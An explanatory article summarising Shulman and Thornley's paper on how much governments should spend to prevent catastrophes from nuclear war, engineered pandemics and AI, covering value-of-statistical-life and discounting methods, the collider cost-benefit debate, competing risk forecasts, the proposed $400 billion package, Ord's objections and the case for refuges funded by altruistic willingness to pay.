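# Shulman and Thornley on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

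## How governments price the risk of death, and earlier arguments about catastrophe

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* is a paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley about public spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, justifies spending far more on this than the US government does now, even if the analysis counts only people alive today. They also propose that longtermists (people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well) should ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own altruism will support.

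Shulman and Thornley first posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2023. It then became Global Priorities Institute Working Paper 8-2024, which lists Shulman as an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Thornley as a researcher at the institute, part of the University of Oxford. A revised text appeared in September 2025 in the open-access volume *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The revision uses newer forecasts and population projections, but its thesis and main risk figures are the same as in the 2023 version.

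### Willingness to pay and discounting

Cost-benefit analysis (CBA) compares a policy's costs with its benefits in money. When the benefit is fewer deaths, analysts value the reduction in risk by what people themselves would pay for it. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $700 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $7 million, and removing the hazard would save one life in expectation. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). It reflects the rate at which people would trade money for small reductions in risk, not the price they would put on their own certain death or the death of a particular neighbour.

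Researchers can estimate the $700 by asking people, which gives their stated preferences, or by watching what people do, which gives their revealed preferences. For example, people buy smoke alarms and bike helmets, and they demand extra pay for servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies rely mainly on studies of such wage premiums, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The risk reductions in question are typically around 1 in 10,000 a year, which matters when someone applies the method to much smaller risks.

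Costs often come now and benefits later, so analysts also discount future amounts, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 7% a year, a benefit of $1,000 ten years from now counts as $1,000 / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $508 today. At 3% it counts as about $744. The usual reasons for discounting are that money spent on one thing could have earned a return elsewhere, and that people prefer to have good things sooner. A benefit of $1,000 a century away counts as about $52 at 3% and about $1.15 at 7%. Standard CBA therefore gives the distant future almost no weight, and a policy that passes the test at these rates does so because of its near-term benefits.

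### The official US figures

Shulman and Thornley take their VSL from the US Department of Transportation, whose primary figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to reflect uncertainty. The method goes back to the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), in which it set the value at $9.1 million and told analysts to test their results at $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well. The department has since adjusted the value for inflation and growth in real incomes. The current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), effective from 20 March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Using this figure in the paper's calculations would raise the value of each life by about a fifth, though inflation would have raised the cost of the policies too.

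The paper's discount rates of 3% and 7% come from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the document in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyse regulations. That version called for calculations at both rates. In November 2023 the Biden administration issued a revision that lowered the rate to 2%, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. The revision also explained when agencies may consider effects outside the United States. The default rate was lower still for effects far in the future, reaching 1.1% for the years 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

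The revision applied to proposed rules only from 1 March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, dates the rescission to January. OMB was acting on an executive order from President Trump. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that experts object that the order conflicts with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. The reversal makes little difference to Shulman and Thornley's argument, because their most cautious estimate already used the 7% rate, which is now official guidance again.

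### Two definitions of catastrophe, and the longtermist argument

The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. If humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, the catastrophe was not existential. The two kinds of catastrophe can differ greatly in probability. Toby Ord, the philosopher whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley mostly use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000. The first figure matters to an analyst counting the deaths of living people, while someone who cares chiefly about the far future will focus on the second.

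The best-known longtermist argument is about existential catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley set it out in three premises:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Their lives will be good in expectation.
3. All else equal, it is better if the future contains more good lives.

These premises imply that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal. A pessimist might doubt that future lives will be good. Philosophers more often object that morality concerns how well people fare and gives no reason to bring additional happy people into existence. People who hold this view can still regard extinction as a disaster for those it kills, but they do not count the absence of future generations as a further loss. Some longtermists also put preventing future suffering ahead of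 making sure that future people exist.

Shulman and Thornley object that the argument rests on a premise many people reject and demands sacrifices that no democracy would accept. Their own case, which uses none of the three premises, is that billions of people now alive might die and would pay something to make that less likely.

### Pricing the end of the world: the collider debate

Earlier writers had also based arguments about catastrophe on the lives of people alive at the time. An early debate concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator that began running at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people worried that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might fuse with nearby nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely on theoretical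 grounds. Two groups of physicists also used astronomical evidence, such as the survival of the Moon, to calculate upper bounds on the risk, and at first presented those bounds as reassuring in themselves.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied the bounds by the world's population. A ceiling of 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and the most conservative bound allowed for 60,000. Kent stressed that these were limits on the risk, not estimates of it. But he also calculated that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk of catastrophe could be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if the lives of future generations were given no value.

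Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and legal scholar, went further in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and ran a full CBA of the collider. The book covered asteroids, climate change and bioterrorism as well, and Posner argued that all of these risks deserved more effort than they were getting. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law article about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider in court, recasts Posner's sum as an equation:

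net benefit = research benefit − cost of building and running − (probability of catastrophe × loss)

Posner put the collider's research benefit at $2.1 billion over ten years after discounting, based on an annual figure he admitted was arbitrary. The cost was $1.7 billion. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year, or 1 in a million over the decade. To price extinction, he multiplied $50,000 per life by 6 billion people, then doubled the result as a crude allowance for future lives. That makes $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss is therefore $500 million, which brings the total cost to $100 million more than the benefit.

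Johnson reran the equation with inputs he considered no less reasonable, and the answer changed sign. He then replaced the $50,000 with $5 million, roughly the value wage studies supported at the time. The table gives the three versions. For the last version, Johnson calculated only the loss, $30 quadrillion, so its final two figures combine that loss with Posner's other inputs.

| Value per life | Research benefit | Loss from extinction | Expected loss | Net result |
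|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (Posner) | $2.1 billion | $500 trillion | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| $35,000 | $3.0 billion | $180 trillion | $0.18 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| $5 million | $2.1 billion | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion | −$29.6 billion |

Johnson concluded that such calculations are too fragile to mean anything. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives in the second version, but restoring it would only reduce the gain to about $950 million. The fragility comes mostly from the guess about the value of the research, which accounts for about three quarters of the swing from a loss to a gain. The price of a life accounts for the rest.

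The choice between $50,000 and $5 million reflects a disagreement of principle. Posner thought willingness to pay falls faster than the risk does, so that people facing a minuscule chance of death might want almost nothing to bear it. Johnson replied that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand, and that a lower price only brings people's irrationality about risk into the analysis. Posner is closer to the definition of the VSL, which is a price for risk reductions and may well vary with their size. But his approach makes the results vary widely. In a talk on the book that Reason covered, he valued each victim of a bioterrorist attack at $7 million, or 140 times his figure for the collider. In *The Big One*, a review of the book for economists, Parson (2007) found the case for taking each risk more seriously persuasive, but judged that Posner had developed his general framework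 thinly and applied it unevenly.

Shulman and Thornley cite Posner as a precedent, but this dispute mostly does not affect their argument. The package of measures they consider would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points (pp) over a decade. That is about half, per year, of the 1-in-10,000 reduction typical of VSL studies, so they can apply the official figure without extending it to one-in-ten-million events. They still have to guess at probabilities. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh accepted that expected-value reasoning is harder to apply when nobody can specify the odds, but argued that abandoning CBA would mean losing a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of extinction.

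### From Matheny to Shulman's 2021 interview

According to Shulman and Thornley, Jason Matheny assessed cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions in 2007 and then appealed to the thresholds that governments use for ordinary life-saving programmes. They warn against this combination because a government that funded every measure it justified would spend more on preventing catastrophes than most of its citizens would accept. Johnson's article shows how large such estimates can become. He counted 6 billion people a year for the 5 billion years until the Sun engulfs the Earth, valued each year of life at $129,000 without discounting, and put the loss from extinction at $3.87 septillion (3.87 × 10²⁴ dollars). On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth nearly $4 trillion. The 2023 paper therefore keeps the ordinary thresholds and counts ordinary benefits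 too.

Seth Baum argued in 2015 that the case for more work against catastrophes doesn't need to appeal to the far future, and Shulman and Thornley say they echo him. They add a calculation, particularly of the costs, which had been hard to estimate. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, an earlier attempt, put the annual cost of reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01% between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion.

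The paper's closest forerunner is an interview Shulman gave in October 2021 to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, published as *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). According to the episode summary, US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, which makes the death of all Americans a $1,300 trillion disaster. If the risk of extinction over the next century is one in six, as Ord has suggested, cutting that risk by a hundredth of itself is worth 1/6 × 1/100 × $1,300 trillion, or about $2.2 trillion. Shulman thought this reduction could cost far less if the money were spent well, with benefits likely more than 1,000 times the costs.

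Shulman gave a political explanation for why governments had not already acted on a case that seems so easy. Spending on flood defences rises after a great flood and dwindles as memories fade, although the yearly odds of a flood have not changed, and voters have no memory of a disaster that has never happened.

The calculation in the interview was rough. It covered a century without discounting, even though at a 7% annual discount rate a death fifty years away counts for only about a thirtieth of a death today. It also didn't estimate the cost of any specific set of policies. In the 2023 paper, Shulman and Thornley shortened the period to ten years, discounted at the official rates, and estimated the cost of a specific list of policies at under $400 billion.

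## The cost-benefit calculation and the challenge to its numbers

### The risk

No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so nobody can estimate the risk from past frequencies. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on published estimates, which draw on near misses, statistical models and trends in technology. They use three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war.

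These don't add up to 18%, because each of Ord's estimates assumes that no other existential catastrophe happens first. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 1.85% a decade. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so each American's risk of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%, assuming everyone is equally exposed. About 6% of Americans will die of something else in the meantime, which lowers the figure to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though it is closer to eight times based on the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite.

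Other estimates vary. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of nuclear war at around 3% a century, while forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11%. Metaculus forecasts also imply a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100, down from 9.6% when Shulman and Thornley first posted the paper.

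Ord's numbers also don't quite measure what the calculation needs. His 3% for pandemics is too low because it leaves out any that would kill 5 billion people but from which humanity would recover. His figure for AI may be too high, since humanity could permanently lose control of its future without most people dying. Counting the whole 5% for nuclear war assumes that every full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities had cooled the planet. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated that a nuclear war between the US and Russia would cause 5.5 billion famine deaths on average. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower chance of nuclear winter, and more success in feeding the survivors. He and Thornley still expect deaths in the billions, but on his view some of these wars would kill fewer than 5 billion. Dropping nuclear war altogether would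 lower the total from 1.85% to about 1.35% a decade, so the calculation can hold even if the nuclear figure is much too high.

### The measures and their cost

Most of the proposed spending is on biological threats. It includes money for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory that would monitor waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley's proposals on nuclear weapons include taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. They also want the government to fund research on AI safety and governance.

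| Item | Basis of the estimate | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefence | Biden administration's 2023 budget request of $88.2 billion for five years, doubled | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $18.4 billion to set up, then $10.4 billion a year | $122.4 billion |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $80 million a year | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures | Authors' upper guess | $10 billion |
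| AI safety and governance | Authors' upper guess | $10 billion |
| **Total** | | **$319.6 billion** |

Shulman and Thornley round the total cost of their package up to $400 billion. About 94% of the itemised cost is for biological measures, although engineered pandemics make up only about a sixth of the risk on Ord's figures. This imbalance matters for judging whether each part of the package is worth its cost.

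### The benefit

Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1pp. The rest of the calculation is arithmetic:

1. A 0.1pp cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055pp.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
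4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, that comes to $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The benefit would be about $1,960 per American, and the cost about $1,210. The discounting is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the government pays everything at the start and that the risk falls only at the end of the decade.

The authors also give results on other assumptions, one of which uses the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), health economists' unit for a year of life in full health. American analysts often consider a medical treatment good value if it costs less than $50,000 per QALY, a threshold that became popular in the mid-1990s. Shulman and Thornley argue that inflation and growth since then would put it above $100,000. The table compares each benefit with the full $400 billion.

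| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1pp cut, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1pp cut, $100,000 per QALY, 7% | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| 0.5pp cut, $7 million a life, 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5pp cut, $11.8 million a life, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

The second row supports the claim that the package is worthwhile even for people who don't care about later generations. The third row only barely passes the cost-benefit test, and at $50,000 per QALY the whole package would fail it unless it cut the risk by more than 0.1pp. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5pp cut is the better estimate. They say only that this makes the benefit-cost ratio "over 5", though their inputs give about 8.

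All these figures omit several benefits. The measures would also prevent smaller disasters and protect people in other countries. Officials in the US and Britain have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to starving in a nuclear winter.

The ratio of 20 is more than twelve times the ratio of 1.6. A factor of about 2.5 comes from using the central value of life and the lower discount rate, both of which come from official guidance. The remaining factor of five comes from Shulman and Thornley's own judgement of how much the package would cut the risk.

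### How large a cut in risk?

To make the 0.1pp figure plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025. The worlds differ in whatever we are unsure about, and each possibility holds in a share of them equal to its probability on the evidence. If the evidence gives the Democrats a 55% chance of winning the next presidential election, they win it in 55% of the worlds. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in every 1,000, and call this "a low bar".

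This explains what a 0.1pp cut means and makes the claim easier to judge, but it provides no evidence that the package would achieve one. At a risk of 1.85%, 18 or 19 worlds in every 1,000 suffer a catastrophe. A 0.1pp cut would save one of them, or about 5%. A 0.5pp cut would save five, or about 27%, which is a lot to expect from a package that spends little on AI or nuclear war.

The package could reduce the risk by somewhat less than 0.1 percentage points and still pass the cost-benefit test. Under the cautious assumptions, it breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, or just over 3% of the assumed risk. With the itemised cost of $319.6 billion, the break-even reduction falls to 0.05 percentage points.

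All these percentages depend on Ord's estimates, and other forecasters are much less worried. In 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, debated such risks for several months in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years at 4% from nuclear war, 2.13% from AI and 0.8% from engineered pathogens. Combined in the same way as Ord's figures, these give about 6.8% by 2100, or 0.9% a decade, which is half the risk in the paper.

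More recent forecasts still disagree about the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts now put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, below the 5% that the tournament's AI experts gave for the same date. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades at 25%. A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a mean Metaculus forecast, as of March 2026, of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Harford mocks such figures as made up.

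The next table shows what share of the risk the package would have to remove to break even under the cautious assumptions, if every catastrophe killed 5 billion people. The last row uses the experts' figure for AI, 2% by 2050, instead of the superforecasters'.

| Risk estimates | Risk per decade | Share the package must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.85% | 3.3% |
| Ord, leaving out nuclear war | 1.35% | 4.6% |
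| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.9% | 7% |
| Superforecasters, with newer AI forecast | 1.4% | 4.3% |

If the package removed 5% of the risk that the superforecasters estimate, the same share as it removes of Ord's, it would fail the cautious test, with a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.8. It would pass if it removed 27%. But the table overstates the package's benefits, because the superforecasters were forecasting disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity, and many of those would kill far fewer than 5 billion people. If each killed exactly 10%, the package would have to remove about 38% of the risk to break even, or 15% with the central value of life and a 3% discount rate. The true requirement lies between what these two death tolls imply. The case for the package is therefore open to serious doubt on the superforecasters' numbers, though on Ord's it needs only a modest reduction in risk.

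The tournament gives no strong reason to prefer the low forecasts or the high ones. For biological catastrophes, Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimated that the tournament's experts expected about 20 times as much annual mortality as the superforecasters, and 140 times the annual risk of extinction. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has since checked the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are known. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. They had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy on these questions was unrelated to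 how worried they were about long-run risks.

### Is every part of the package worth its price?

Ord himself was among the first to challenge the calculation. When Shulman and Thornley posted the paper in 2023, he welcomed the project and agreed that concern for people now alive could justify substantial spending, but he doubted that these numbers were enough. CBA requires each additional dollar to be worth spending. A package with an average ratio of 1.6 probably contains some items with higher ratios and some that fail this test. A government applying the test properly would drop the items that fail, leaving a smaller programme, perhaps much smaller.

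Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should address this. But he said the assumptions behind the 1.6 figure were very cautious, and that with more reasonable ones each measure would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

Judging by the itemised costs, Ord's worry seems to apply mainly to the biological measures, which cost about $300 billion. Under the cautious assumptions, these measures would have to cut the risk by about 0.046 percentage points to pay for themselves by preventing global catastrophes alone. That is 15% of the risk from engineered pandemics on Ord's figures, and about 45% on the superforecasters'. This is far more demanding than cutting the total risk by 3%.

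However, Shulman and Thornley give a separate argument for these measures in a footnote, and it is perhaps the most persuasive in the paper. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the US $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year, and the biological measures cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics on this scale have happened about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%, so the measures would need to prevent about one in five of them. The benefit is only slightly larger than the cost, but Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million, so their estimate may be too low.

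Shulman and Thornley still have to assume that the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics, which they say "seems easily achievable". But the 1% comes from history, so they don't have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

If this argument works, it justifies 94% of the package's cost, and only the $20 billion for nuclear and AI measures still has to be justified by preventing global catastrophes. That spending would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or saved about one world in 32,000 in the thought experiment. Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures, and a measure that made war more likely would not be worth having at any price.

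Ord's next objection was that analysts usually frown on basing large funding decisions on speculative estimates. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but pointed out that a speculative estimate, if unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats an uncertain risk as zero. But it doesn't show that the estimates are unbiased, and people who study catastrophes may well have chosen the subject because they were already worried about them.

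Another commenter, who had lobbied the British government on disaster planning, warned that officials would not see a ratio of 1.6 as a priority. He suggested 3 as a reasonable bar and 5 as a good case. After these exchanges, Shulman and Thornley added a paragraph with the 0.5pp estimate and the ratios above 5 and 20, and kept it in the 2025 revision. The paragraph shows how cautious the original inputs were but gives no new evidence for the larger cut in risk.

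### Countries smaller than the United States

Ord also pointed out that the argument is much weaker outside the US. Britain has about a fifth as many people, so a fifth as many would benefit, and its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the central American figure. The benefit is therefore about 25 times smaller. If Britain alone paid the full US price, the ratio of 20 would fall to about 0.8, and the cautious ratio of 1.6 to roughly 0.1.

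The price would be lower for Britain, because an observatory covering the US costs more than one covering Britain. More importantly, Britain need not pay alone. Preventing a catastrophe for Americans also prevents it for everyone else, so countries can share the cost. On the assumptions behind the ratio of 20, the package is worth about $320 billion to Britain, so Britain would gain by contributing any smaller amount that secured the rest of the funding. The same reasoning could justify larger programmes, such as Shulman and Thornley's hypothetical measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1pp. On the cautious assumptions, that measure is worth only $646 billion to the US, but it could be worth well over its cost to a coalition of countries.

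Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, as a success. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that it worked partly because CBA showed the US would gain by acting alone, and would gain more if others joined. The same could be true of the package for the US, if its benefit-cost ratio is comfortably above 1. For smaller countries, the case depends on an international agreement, and Ord thought this weakened the claim that advocates never need to ask governments for more than CBA supports.

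## Why longtermists are asked to accept a cost-benefit limit

Ord's point about smaller countries matters because the second half of the paper is about what longtermists should ask governments for. Shulman and Thornley compare two policies. A government with a CBA-driven catastrophe policy funds every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, and no others. A government with a strong longtermist policy treats the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad, and sets its spending and laws accordingly.

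Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should campaign for the CBA-driven policy, even though the second policy might seem to suit their aims better. They argue that voters would never accept the second policy, and that the CBA-driven one would reduce existential risk "by almost as much". They also want longtermists to commit themselves to going no further, so that other people can trust them with political influence.

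### What voters would refuse

Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it followed the longtermist argument to its conclusion. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small existential risks. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents would be permanently cut off from the rest of the world and trained to rebuild civilization. To fund these measures quickly, it would raise taxes and cut spending on Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts, which have little effect on existential risk. Very cautious regulation would also delay cures for diseases.

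Shulman and Thornley call this policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it leads to this policy.

Ord rejected the charge of overshooting, arguing that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits on what a government may force anyone to sacrifice. People who believe that everyone matters equally regardless of birthplace don't conclude that a country must impoverish itself for foreigners. Ord added that in many moral traditions, extinction is especially bad for other reasons, such as the idea that each generation belongs to a partnership stretching back thousands of generations and should not be the one to end it. His own proposals were also modest, and in *The Precipice* he suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of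 its income on protecting its future.

Thornley replied that the charge applied only to the best-known longtermist argument. He accepted that others don't overshoot, but said they don't set a limit on government spending. An official who accepts that extinction is especially bad still doesn't know how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. CBA has the advantage of providing that threshold, although the threshold depends on which official values the analyst uses.

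Thornley also thought Ord's suggested 1% of income was a good target, but it is about five times the yearly cost of the paper's package. Ord had compared the target with the package's full $400 billion, which is about 2% of one year's US output. That sum covers ten years, so the package costs about 0.2% of output a year. Nobody has shown that CBA would support spending the rest of the 1%.

Ord also objected that the paper was attacking a straw man, since he knew of no serious advocate of imposing strong longtermism on voters regardless of feasibility. Thornley agreed that the paper wasn't aimed at anyone in particular. He wanted to reassure policymakers who had heard only the best-known argument and might assume that longtermists were working towards such a policy.

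### Would the cost-benefit policy reduce existential risk almost as much?

Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for thinking so. The first is that the best measures for saving lives in the near term are often also the best for preventing extinction. Work on AI safety and pandemic prevention ranks high for both purposes. Nuclear war is a partial exception, because Ord thinks a full-scale war is about 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one. A strong longtermist government would therefore probably move some money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemics.

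The other reason is that each preventive measure makes the others less useful. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented figures for engineered pathogens. They suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that such a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size leads to an existential catastrophe. Paying biomedical researchers to work more safely would halve the first chance, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the second.

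| Measures funded | Chance of outbreak | Chance that an outbreak becomes existential | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Safer research | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Observatory | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Both | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

Whichever measure the government funds first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25. Although returns diminish, funding only one measure doesn't reduce risk by "almost as much" as funding both, because it forgoes a third of the available reduction and leaves twice as much risk.

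The effect is also weak unless the early measures remove most of the risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their package would remove between 5% and 27% of the risk of a global catastrophe. If effects multiply as in the example, any further measure would still be at least 73% as effective as without the package. A full CBA-driven policy might fund more than this package, and so leave less risk for other measures to remove. Even so, the claim depends mostly on whether the measures that fail a cost-benefit test are poor at reducing existential risk.

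Shulman and Thornley say that they are, but offer little evidence. They plot measures on a graph by lives saved and existential risk reduced per dollar, but say the positions are provisional and the graph is not to scale.

On the earlier calculation, with the central value of life and a 3% discount rate, each 0.1pp cut in risk is worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans, so a measure that fails the test on these benefits must cost more than that per 0.1pp. If a government spent an extra $1 trillion a year on such measures, roughly the size of the US defence budget, it could remove at most another 0.6pp over the decade. Living people would get poor value for their money, but a strong longtermist would gladly pay to remove 0.6pp, which is a third of the total risk on Ord's figures. "Almost as much" is therefore true only if measures anywhere near this price don't exist or are too few to matter.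 That is plausible, since there must eventually be few good uses left for more research and monitoring money, but the paper doesn't establish it.

International cost-sharing would narrow the gap between the policies by letting more measures pass the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley give the example of moving from fossil fuels to renewable energy. They think climate change adds to existential risk mainly by causing conflict and making societies less able to withstand other disasters.

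Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, warn that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert all of them, even if averting each one alone would pass a cost-benefit test. Paying to avert one leaves people with less to spend, which makes each further sacrifice harder to bear. At 0.2% of output a year, the package is too small for this to matter much, but it would matter for a government that kept adding expensive measures and tested each as if it were the only one.

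### Refuges and what citizens would pay for them

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for measures that would do a lot for humanity's long-term prospects but very little for people alive now. Their main example is refuges, large and well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. A refuge would save only a tiny share of the population, so it does badly in a cost-benefit test based on people's own safety.

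Shulman and Thornley's solution is to count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP), which is what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The idea comes from a 2017 article by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued that people are worse off when something they care about morally is damaged, such as wilderness, animals or the prospects of future generations. They argued that the best measure of this loss is what people would pay to prevent it, and that agencies should include that sum in their analyses.

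There are some precedents in US law:

- In 2010 the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings for disabled people. It noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who didn't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each for other people's access.
- In 2012 the department estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape, and used the figure to justify standards for prisons.
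- In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected the Department of the Interior's method of measuring environmental damage. The method left out the value people place on knowing that pristine wilderness exists, even if they never expect to visit it.

Posner and Sunstein suggest that courts might strike down a regulation as arbitrary if the agency ignored such values. But the precedents involve living people or existing places, and it would be a further step to count what citizens would pay so that people who may never be born can exist.

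One objection to including AWTP is that people's concern for the costs to others cancels out their concern for the benefits. Most people who care about their neighbours care about the neighbours' tax bills as well as their safety, so an analyst should count both. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for the refuges we build, which is right as long as the government doesn't borrow the money. Another objection is that people with moral commitments can give to charity. But many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too, and a government can guarantee this through taxes.

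If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year (330 million × $5) on pure longtermist goods. Shulman and Thornley say this is enough for extensive refuges, and a commenter on the forum similarly thought $1 billion could achieve a lot. Shulman and Thornley also expect the first few refuges to provide most of the benefit, so they think spending at this level would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would.

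The $5 is an illustration, though, and the surveys Shulman and Thornley cite measured moral judgements. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe in which almost everyone dies but humanity survives. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

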